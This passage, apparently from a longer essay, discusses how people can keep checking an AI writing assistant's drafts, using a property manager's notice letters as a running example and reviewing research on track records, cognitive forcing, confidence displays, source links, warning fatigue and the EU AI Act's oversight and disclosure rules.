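Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence. To use it, the layperson has to know which of the expert's past answers were right. Goldman argues that this is possible because an answer only an expert can give today may become obvious to everyone later. Few people can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will be able to tell on the day. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose an engine can tell whether it runs after a mechanic has worked on it.

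Many of the assistant's errors are never discovered this way, because the tenant doesn't know the lease either. The manager can still estimate its error rate by checking a random sample of old letters against the leases. Fifty letters without an error would be weaker evidence than they seem, because if 6 per cent of the notice periods were wrong, a sample of fifty would contain no errors about one time in twenty. To rule out an error rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence, the manager would need about 300 error-free letters.

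The sample a user checks also has to resemble the work they leave unchecked. Magnus uses the term "calibration" for the common method of testing a source on matters we know and then trusting it on matters we don't. This is reasonable with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where ours does. He found it misleading with ChatGPT, which could give a quite good explanation of the argument from inductive risk and then get a closely related idea, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, badly wrong. In one reply it listed the thesis's namesakes as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

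That was a 2023 system, and current ones make far fewer such mistakes. But a model may still be less reliable on subjects its training data barely covered, as Heersmink and colleagues note, and outsiders rarely know which subjects those are. The manager should test the assistant on leases rather than capital cities, and retest it after a major update.

Duede is more sceptical, and argues that past success, whether of a particular deep learning model or of the technology in general, can't by itself justify believing that the model is reliable. The objection is strongest when the next case differs from earlier ones. After three hundred correct letters about ordinary flats, the manager has some reason to trust the next letter about an ordinary flat, but not much reason to trust one about a lease for a houseboat.

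### Can an expert vouch for the system?

People who can't judge an instrument usually depend on someone who can. Office workers can rely on the thermometer without understanding it because an engineer who does can confirm that it works. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues that machine learning often leaves users without this assurance. If even specialists can't explain why a system gives a particular output, they can't take responsibility for its outputs in general. Heersmink and colleagues apply this "epistemic responsibility gap" to chatbots. A property lawyer can say whether one draft is correct, and an AI researcher can say when errors are likely, but neither can vouch for what the assistant will write next.

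Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, finds a similar problem in research, where knowledge depends on networks of scientists who trust one another's work. Opaque AI tools now do some of that work, and the usual account of scientific trust doesn't explain their role.

Durán addresses the gap with *computational reliabilism*, the view that an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if nobody can see how. Medicine offers some support for this, since doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. An expert could likewise vouch for an assistant by testing it on thousands of leases. But this assurance would cover only the version and the kinds of lease tested, so it would not fully close Grindrod's gap.

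Reliability also doesn't determine who is answerable for a false statement. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that asserting something is an action, so if machines can't be responsible for their actions, they can't be held to account for what they seem to assert. The paper calls this lack of accountability a "testimony gap". When the manager signs the letter, the tenant can at least hold the manager to the promise.

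Magnus concludes that we should trust chatbots only if we can clearly explain why, and rejects Nguyen's unquestioning attitude towards them. Their views are closer than this suggests, because Nguyen allows people to question a thing thoroughly before deciding to trust it, and to have good reasons for doing so. A manager who has tested 300 notice periods can explain why the next one needs no check. Magnus's objection applies to a manager whose only reason is that the drafts have always seemed fine.

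### How much checking is enough

A simple model shows what happens when people check less as a system improves. Let e be the share of outputs that contain an error, c the share that the user checks, and d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one. If the user chooses which outputs to check at random, then

undetected errors = e(1 − cd)

The table uses invented numbers, with d at 80 per cent throughout.

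| | Error rate (e) | Share checked (c) | Errors per 1,000 drafts | Errors caught | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early assistant** | 10% | 60% | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| **Much better assistant, few checks** | 2% | 5% | 20 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| **Much better assistant, same checks as before** | 2% | 60% | 20 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| **Slightly better assistant, few checks** | 6% | 5% | 60 | 2.4 | 57.6 |

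The much better assistant makes a fifth as many errors, but because the manager now checks so little, undetected errors fall less than threefold, from 5.2 to 1.92 per cent of drafts. With the slightly better assistant, more errors reach tenants than before, even though it makes fewer.

This doesn't mean that the manager should go on checking 60 per cent of drafts. With the much better assistant, that would take 550 more checks per thousand drafts and catch about nine more errors. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on what a check costs and how much harm an error does. A check is worth its cost when

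cost of the check < e × d × loss from an undetected error

If e is 2 per cent, d is 80 per cent and the loss is 500 dollars, a check is worth up to 8 dollars. Suppose the manager's time costs 30 dollars an hour. Spending two minutes checking the notice clause costs 1 dollar, so it is worthwhile. Spending half an hour reading the whole lease to confirm that nothing forbids a dog costs 15 dollars, which is too much unless a mistake would cost more than about 940 dollars. If a misspelling would cost 2 dollars, checking for one is worth about 3 cents.

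The loss should include harm to other people. A wrong notice period might cost the manager 20 dollars in apologies and the tenant 480 dollars in lost wages and a ruined weekend. A manager who counted only the 20 dollars would value the check at 32 cents and skip it. The rule also treats losses as sums of money that average out over many letters, which is a poor way to think about a mistake that could make someone lose their home.

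Checking a few well-chosen drafts can catch more errors than checking many at random. Suppose the manager still checks only 5 per cent of the better assistant's drafts, but picks ones that contain half the errors. Undetected errors then fall to 2% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.2 per cent, close to the 1.04 per cent from checking 60 per cent at random.

To apply the rule, though, the manager has to recognize that this draft is one of the important ones. A manager reading for tone may not realize that "one day's notice" is a legal term. A standing rule to check every notice period helps, but the manager can easily miss one in a sentence such as "The plumber will call tomorrow morning."

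### Hygiene for a tool one does not notice

Andy Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly take in resources from outside the body. If so, we can't protect ourselves just by keeping AI out of our thinking. Clark's answer includes what he calls "extended cognitive hygiene". A podcast episode about the article, with the same title, describes this as a new set of skills for reasoning with AI's support.

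People can practise such skills even on a tool they have stopped noticing, much as ordinary hygiene deals with things they can't see. Cooks wash their hands after handling raw chicken without waiting to notice bacteria. The chicken prompts them to wash, and after enough practice they hardly have to think about it.

The manager could similarly open the lease before signing any letter that gives a date, compare twenty old letters with their leases on the first Monday of each month, and repeat the comparison after an update. The signature, the calendar and the announcement of an update serve as cues, so the manager doesn't need to notice the assistant while writing. These habits also provide the feedback that the unconscious monitoring Clark described in 2015 would need in order to learn which drafts are likely to be wrong.

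Routines work less well when there is no clear occasion for them. A writer who accepts forty short suggestions in an hour has nothing like the signature to prompt a check after each one. People also can't practise hygiene on a system they don't know is there, such as one that sorted their messages before they arrived. If hygiene includes judging mid-sentence whether a suggestion deserves trust, the writer has to notice the suggestion. Clark's proposal is therefore practical for an unnoticed tool to the extent that it consists of habits prompted by outside cues.

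### Who should check

Someone or something other than the user can also check the AI's work, and can often do it better. Four kinds of check would suit the manager's office in different ways.

| | Well placed to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic test** | A notice period that differs from the one in the office's lease records | Anything nobody thought to test for, or a mistake in the records |
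| **Professional reviewer** | A clause that is unlawful or badly worded | Errors in letters that never reach the reviewer, or that arrive in too large a pile |
| **Auditor** | A pattern across thousands of letters | The letter that goes out today |
| **User** | A letter that doesn't do what the user wanted | Errors in matters the user doesn't know or isn't thinking about |

An automatic test is the obvious remedy for the wrong notice period. Once the office has entered the terms of each lease, software can compare them with every draft with almost no effort, and the four-hundredth comparison is as reliable as the first. In the model, c rises to 100 per cent for this type of error. But someone still has to decide what to test and keep the records correct.

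Auditors can find errors too rare for one person to recognise as a pattern. If one draft in a thousand contains a certain mistake, a manager who sends forty letters a day will send one such letter about every five weeks. An auditor who checks 10,000 letters from many offices against the leases should find about ten such mistakes, perhaps enough to see that most concern furnished flats. The findings come too late for those ten tenants but can show everyone else what to check.

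Adding checkers helps most when they don't make the same mistakes. If a test and a reviewer each miss 20 per cent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both. If both rely on the same faulty summary of the lease, they may miss the same errors, and the figure could stay at 20 per cent. Goldman's point about the guru's followers applies here, especially when one AI model reviews another's work. People may also check less carefully because they know someone else is checking, so the manager, the reviewer and the person who maintains the test need to agree on who is responsible for what.

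The manager can hand over much of the checking for accuracy but has to judge personally whether the letter serves its purpose. Suppose the tenant with the cold flat has called and agreed to let the plumber in tomorrow. The assistant drafts a letter giving two days' notice, as the lease requires. The letter passes the automatic test, and a lawyer would approve it. But it would leave the tenant without heating for an extra day, and the manager wanted the repair done as soon as possible. A reviewer could spot the problem only if the manager had mentioned the call.

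Even this judgement can be wrong, because the experiments with slanted writing assistants suggest that reading a fluent draft may change what people think they wanted to say. A manager who writes "plumber tomorrow" on a notepad before opening the draft can check the draft against that note.

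## Designs that keep AI open to question during fluent work

The notepad helps only if the manager remembers to use it. The assistant's designer could build in a reminder instead, but a reminder that stopped work forty times a day would make the assistant a bad tool. Wheeler proposes a compromise in which the user becomes aware of a smart tool without being interrupted during skilled work.

### Road signs, music and muzak

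Wheeler models such designs on road signs and a map program's spoken directions. A driver looking for Edinburgh Castle notices a sign pointing right and turns right without interrupting her driving. Because she has noticed the sign, she can also disagree with it. If she thought the castle was on the left, she has a chance to see the conflict and decide which to believe. Wheeler bases this on Heidegger, who treated signs as a special kind of equipment that guides skilled activity by entering awareness.

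Wheeler also borrows a contrast from David Byrne's book *How Music Works*. The Muzak corporation piped specially recorded tunes into American workplaces, calm ones when workers were energetic and livelier ones when they flagged, to keep them working at a steady pace. The recordings had flattened dynamics so that workers would hear them without listening. Ordinary music invites people to listen, and noticing it doesn't mean anything has gone wrong. Wheeler worries that smart tools will steer people without their knowledge, as muzak did, and wants some of these tools to be more like music. He accepts that simpler tools can still go unnoticed.

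The architect Usman Haque had proposed something more intrusive. He and a collaborator built *Evolving Sonic Environment*, a room with a network of simple processing units that responded to the sound of people moving. Over time, the network formed categories for these movements, often ones a human observer would not have used. Haque wanted people to hold "conversations" with such buildings to compare their own idea of the space with the machine's. An assistant designed this way might ask the manager why the plumber has to come so soon and then argue for another day. Wheeler doubts that people normally want misunderstandings and arguments with their tools.

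Wheeler cites a 2020 study by Leon Reicherts and Yvonne Rogers, in which a hidden person posed as a conversational assistant and prompted novices about which chart to make from their data. They concluded that conversation suits unfamiliar or open-ended problems, while ordinary graphical controls suit people who know what they are looking for. So the manager might welcome a dialogue about the first houseboat lease but not about the fortieth boiler.

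Wheeler cites a 2013 study of a device that clips onto a supermarket trolley as evidence that a middle course exists. When a shopper scans a product, a row of lights shows how far the food has travelled, and a cartoon face shows how the shopper's choices compare with other people's. Shoppers said that the device did not disturb them, although it slowed them down. When the face was neutral or unhappy, they scanned more alternatives. Wheeler takes the slowing as a sign that shoppers could assess the device critically, but they were reconsidering their choice of product. Scanning more products does not test whether the device's mileage figures are correct.

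The road sign has the same weakness, because a driver can disagree with it only if she already has some idea where the castle is. A first-time visitor will follow a sign that a prankster has turned round. Wheeler calls his proposal speculative, and it leaves open what a tool should bring to its user's attention. A clear voice announcing "one day's notice" would be as noticeable as any road sign, but the manager might still send the letter.

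### Showing the seams

A designer could instead draw attention to the places where a system is likely to fail. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example inspired by real lending systems. Nadia, a loan officer, sees that an AI system has rejected Ahmed, a very good customer with four active loans. The system's explanation looks fine to her. But the developers last updated the system in 2020, when applicants could have only three active loans, and new rules in 2021 raised the limit to five. If Nadia knew this, she could send the application for manual review.

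Ehsan and colleagues use the term *seam* for such a mismatch between a designer's assumptions and the conditions of use. *Seamful design* means choosing which seams to show users and which to hide. The idea comes from Weiser, who praised invisible tools but also wanted systems with "beautiful seams".

Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, use the mobile phone to illustrate the choice between showing and hiding a seam. A phone shows its signal strength, which helps its owner decide where to stand. It normally hides the handover of a call from one mast to another, because few people can do anything with that information. Users also find their own uses for seams. Chalmers, MacColl and Bell note in *Seamful Design* that people can credibly blame poor reception when they want to end a call, and sometimes do so even when the signal is strong.

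Chalmers and MacColl learnt about hidden seams from their own system for a Glasgow exhibition. One visitor walked round the rooms with a handheld computer while two others toured a virtual-reality version and a web version. A shared map showed each person as an exact point, but the ultrasonic sensors that located the walking visitor were within about half a metre only half the time. The point sometimes jumped by as much as two metres, which made it hard for the visitors to tell what the others were looking at. Chalmers and MacColl concluded that a blurred area might have served them better. They list four policies for presenting information that may be wrong:

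- **Pessimistic:** show only information known to be correct.
- **Optimistic:** show everything as if it were correct.
- **Cautious:** show the uncertainty.
- **Opportunistic:** make use of the uncertainty, for example to get people to pause and reflect.

The draft that promised one day's notice followed the optimistic policy. A pessimistic assistant would have left the notice period blank, and the manager would have had to fill it in. A cautious one would have written "one day" and added "lease not opened". The manager needs a cue like these because a wrong notice period doesn't jump the way the point on the museum map does.

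"Lease not opened" is more practical than a general warning because the software can take it from a record of which files the assistant used, without requiring the assistant to judge whether its own answer is right. The manager can also see from it what to do next. But someone has to foresee which seams will matter, and the developers of Nadia's system might not have known about the new lending rules either.

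The evidence for seamful AI is still mostly about design. Ehsan and colleagues worked through imagined cases with 43 practitioners and users, who used the method to foresee harms and trace them to particular seams. The researchers did not test whether people who see a seam catch more errors. Showing every seam would not help either. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining language models to non-experts, cites Inman and Ribes's observation that no system reveals everything, so every designer has to choose what to conceal.

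### Asking for a reason

Another approach makes people think before they can accept an output. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a simple version with students on a data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had prompted GPT-4.1 to make four suggestions sound and four flawed. The flawed ones cited invented research, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results or proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

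One group accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and another also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The table gives the percentage of suggestions students accepted.

| | Flawed suggestions | Sound suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **Click only** | 65 | 81 |
| **Click and written reason** | 41 | 86 |

The small difference for sound suggestions could be due to chance, but the drop for flawed ones is too large for that. Having to give reasons therefore made students better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, not just more suspicious of all suggestions.

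It also took time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. At that rate, forty drafts a day would take the manager an extra quarter of an hour.

Even so, students who gave reasons accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Many of their reasons were only "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some repeated the benefits that the AI had promised. They did better when they could find the flaw by thinking. Most of those who rejected the misinterpreted results correctly identified the faulty logic. The wrong notice period is harder to catch because the manager has to check the draft against the lease. A manager who had to give a reason might open the lease, or might type "standard notice" without checking.

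### Answering before the machine does

Designers call such requirements *cognitive forcing*, a term from medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Much of the research on cognitive forcing with AI starts from a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. They made people either give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

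Having users answer before they see the AI's draft looks well suited to silent failures, because users can then notice when the draft differs from their own answer. If the manager types "two days" and the draft says "one day", the manager will see the conflict. This works only if the manager knows the right period or looks it up, because a manager who guesses "one day" will see the same wrong answer in the draft.

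Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, measured the drawbacks of such designs. Twenty-four people wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward versions of it, and with no AI. One version made them draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. The others required a prompt of at least twenty words, hid the reply after fifteen seconds, showed it only while the user held down four keys, limited it to one sentence, or answered only with questions.

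All six versions increased people's workload and their sense that the writing was their own. With the ordinary chatbot, a paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average. The twenty-word rule added 3.41 minutes, and the questions added 2.96. On average, people took longer with every awkward version than without AI, which removes one of the main reasons for using an assistant. Drafting an answer first caused the smallest rise in frustration, but it did not reliably improve people's memory of what they had written.

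Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught errors, so the extra effort might have improved accuracy in ways their figures don't show. They also found that people look for ways around a rule. One participant met the twenty-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request.

Other trials suggest that what users are asked matters as much as the delay. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Those who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, but participants rated the question about changes as more helpful.

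That comparison overstates how well the better question worked. Neither question on its own reliably changed how often people accepted faulty work, compared with having no question. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that those who looked for assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those without a question.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews a wider range of attempts to match reliance to reliability and finds mixed results. A compulsory step can also become a formality. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system for reviewing research literature in which people approve the AI's work at set points. After a short session, 22 of 63 users reported high trust in its summaries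 without further human checking. Such users could click through every approval screen without checking the work, and the record would still show full oversight.

### Stating how sure the system is

Confidence scores take less effort to use, since users only have to read them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three versions with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions, of which the AI got four right and four wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no scores. Everyone could search the web or open links before answering.

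Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them search the web and open links less, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. Both the overall and step-by-step scores lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Each level of detail had its own visual format, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused these effects.

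The red shading also illustrates how little some scores have to do with truth. A language model produces text in pieces called tokens and gives each one a probability. For a word made of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the display showed

uncertainty = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would get an uncertainty of about 29 per cent. The figure measures how predictable the wording was. If most leases in the training data allow one day's notice, "one" might be highly predictable and appear unshaded, even though this lease says two.

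People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI. Some read a percentage as the chance that the whole answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought that a very confident system had already checked its work, so a high score would have led her to skip the check it was meant to guide.

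Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, comparing several displays of confidence and sources with a plain answer. The displays had small effects on how people saw the chatbot and its answer, which disappeared once people learnt whether the answer was correct. That isn't surprising, because people have less use for signs of reliability once they know the outcome. But in ordinary use the manager seldom finds out whether the answer was correct, so even a small effect could last. The experiment measured impressions such as trust and perceived accuracy, which don't show whether anyone would have opened the lease.

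Wording also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people rely less on wrong answers that begin "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

### Putting the source within reach

Links to sources are more promising in principle, because they let people check a claim without judging the system, but few people follow them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots. People hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, but even then they hovered over only about 22 per cent and clicked on about 12 per cent. Satisfaction stayed high, so users evidently did not feel anything was missing.

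Researchers also fail to check references, even though they have professional reasons to do so. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 13 of 75 researchers admitted citing AI-suggested papers they had not read. Of 30 reviewers, 77 per cent said they did not check references thoroughly. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be higher.

Links can still help the people who use them. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier work in which verifiable sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and helped them rely appropriately on right ones. Explanations without such sources tended to increase reliance on both. Designers therefore need to make checking so easy that people do it. Warren and colleagues mention studies in which people often ignored links to other pages but engaged more with evidence that opened in the same window.

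*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants, that suggest why. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A link to a forty-page lease saves the manager little effort. A better design would show the sentence from clause 14 beside "one day's notice", so the manager could compare them in two seconds. A check is worth making only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort, so this design would make many more checks worthwhile.

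The assistant could still display the wrong clause, or one from an earlier version of the lease. The software should therefore copy the text directly from the current lease, with the clause number and date, rather than have the assistant reproduce it from memory.

### Marking the AI's words

Marking which words came from an AI can help writers who forget where a phrase came from. A text editor could show accepted suggestions in another colour until the writer confirms them. This would be most useful for inline suggestions, which otherwise look the same as the writer's own text. It would also help a colleague who opens the document later.

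Md Naimul Hoque and colleagues built HaLLMark, a writing tool of this kind that displays a writer's exchanges with the AI alongside the text. Thirteen creative writers tried it in a 2024 study and said it helped them keep a sense of control and ownership. The study did not test whether they caught more false statements, which would require an experiment like the one with coloured borders in the tenants' office.

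*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tests a related remedy that adds no step to the work. People relied on the AI less in their writing when it was described as having values. This suggests that what writers believe about an AI can affect how they use it, even while they are writing fluently. But relying on it less helps only if people reject more of its bad suggestions than its good ones.

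Marks also lose information as a writer edits. If the assistant writes "one day's notice" and the manager changes the rest of the sentence, the software has to decide whether the sentence is still the AI's. Colouring the whole sentence would overstate the AI's part, and colouring three words might make them look like a spelling correction. If the assistant drafted the whole letter, every line would have the same colour, and the manager could not tell from it which line matters.

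### Warnings that fade

The main objection to all these remedies is that people get used to them. Users soon stop noticing a notice that appears above every draft, just as they stopped noticing the assistant. If they can't ignore an interruption, they will try to get round it or switch it off. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, let it run without asking for their approval more often than new users do.

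Research on computer security supports the objection. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition, though it recovered at least partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about what the apps could access. Both declines were smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

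Hospitals have had the same problem with software that warns doctors about drug doses and interactions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. Many were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct. But doctors who have rightly dismissed many alerts may start dismissing them without reading them.

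Short experiments with AI have less consistent results. *PaperTrail* cites one in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen were effective. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, all the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, yet those who only had to click still accepted most of the flawed suggestions. Both results could hold, since the wording of the disclaimers and the difficulty of the tasks may have differed. Neither experiment shows what happens after three months, nor do the trials of forcing and confidence scores, which were also short.

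Timing affects whether people heed a warning. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins et al., 2016) found that people were more likely to disregard a security message if it interrupted another task than if it came at a natural pause. A manager composing a sentence to an upset tenant would find it hard to think about clause 14 as well. It would be better to raise the clause just after the manager presses "send", while the software holds the letter back. Inline suggestions offer no such pause, so writing software might hold its questions until the writer has finished the paragraph.

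### Prompts for some drafts only

Designers can slow habituation by showing fewer prompts, and the obvious drafts to choose are the ones that the assistant is unsure about. Suppose the assistant flags a share s of its wrong drafts and a share f of its correct ones. If e is the error rate, then

share of prompts that reveal an error = e·s / [e·s + (1 − e)·f]

The table uses invented figures, with s at 70 per cent and f at 5 per cent, for 1,000 drafts.

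| | Wrong drafts | Prompts on wrong drafts | Prompts on correct drafts | Prompts that reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error rate of 2%** | 20 | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| **Error rate of 0.2%** | 2 | 1.4 | 49.9 | 3% |

At forty drafts a day, the less accurate assistant would interrupt the manager two or three times, and more than one prompt in five would be worthwhile, which seems tolerable. The more accurate assistant would interrupt almost as often, but about 97 per cent of its prompts would be false alarms. Users will learn to ignore a more accurate assistant's prompts unless its self-assessment improves along with its answers.

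Selective prompts may also lead managers to take the absence of a prompt as approval, like the interviewee who thought that high confidence meant the AI had checked. In the first row, six wrong drafts arrive without a prompt. These are likely to be the silent failures, since the assistant did not detect their errors. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods often leave models overconfident even when they are wrong.

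Prompts that depend on the stakes avoid some of this difficulty. Software can recognise that a letter gives a tenant notice without determining whether "one day" is right, and it could hold back every such letter until the manager has seen the clause. But important letters may be common. If a third of the manager's letters arrange visits, this rule would produce about thirteen prompts a day, most of them on correct drafts, and the manager would soon stop reading the prompts.

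The software could interrupt less often if it considered both the stakes and a recorded fact about the draft. For example, it might interrupt only when a letter gives notice and the assistant has not opened the lease. Each prompt would then tell the user that the assistant had not checked the lease, which would be true even if the notice period turned out to be right. This rule would miss cases in which the assistant opened the lease and misread it, so the software should still show the lease's notice clause beside the draft.

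Selective prompts therefore only partly answer the objection. They are most likely to keep people's attention when they are rare, are triggered by something the software can check, and can be resolved quickly by the user. Prompts based on the model's own uncertainty estimates will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Where such errors would be serious, an automatic test or another person has to catch them.

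### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these aims a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency known as automation bias.

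Nadia's system would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that drafts routine letters to tenants generally would not. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products with their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

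Article 14 leaves providers to work out how to keep overseers aware of their bias. A sentence in the manual would do little, because training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in the older research on pilots and operators. Telling Nadia that the system still applies the 2020 limit would give her a reason to doubt Ahmed's rejection in particular, which a general warning that people trust machines too much would not.

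Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets disclosure rules that cover many systems that are not high-risk. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also add a machine-readable mark to generated text, images, sound and video so that it can be detected as artificial, with exceptions that include help with standard editing. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Act as adopted set Article 50 to apply from 2 August 2026.

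Disclosure helps people who would not otherwise know the source. For instance, a doctor who reads a colleague's note might ask about allergies after seeing that software had drafted it. But a machine-readable mark doesn't help a reader whose software doesn't display it, and Article 50 would not normally require the manager to tell a tenant that AI had drafted a private letter.

Disclosure adds almost nothing for people who already know they are using AI. Everyone in Shaw and Nave's experiments knew that the answers came from a chatbot, and most still followed the wrong ones. The manager also knows that AI writes the drafts. A "drafted by AI" label would be the same whether a letter promised one day's notice or two, so it wouldn't help the manager catch a mistake in the notice period.
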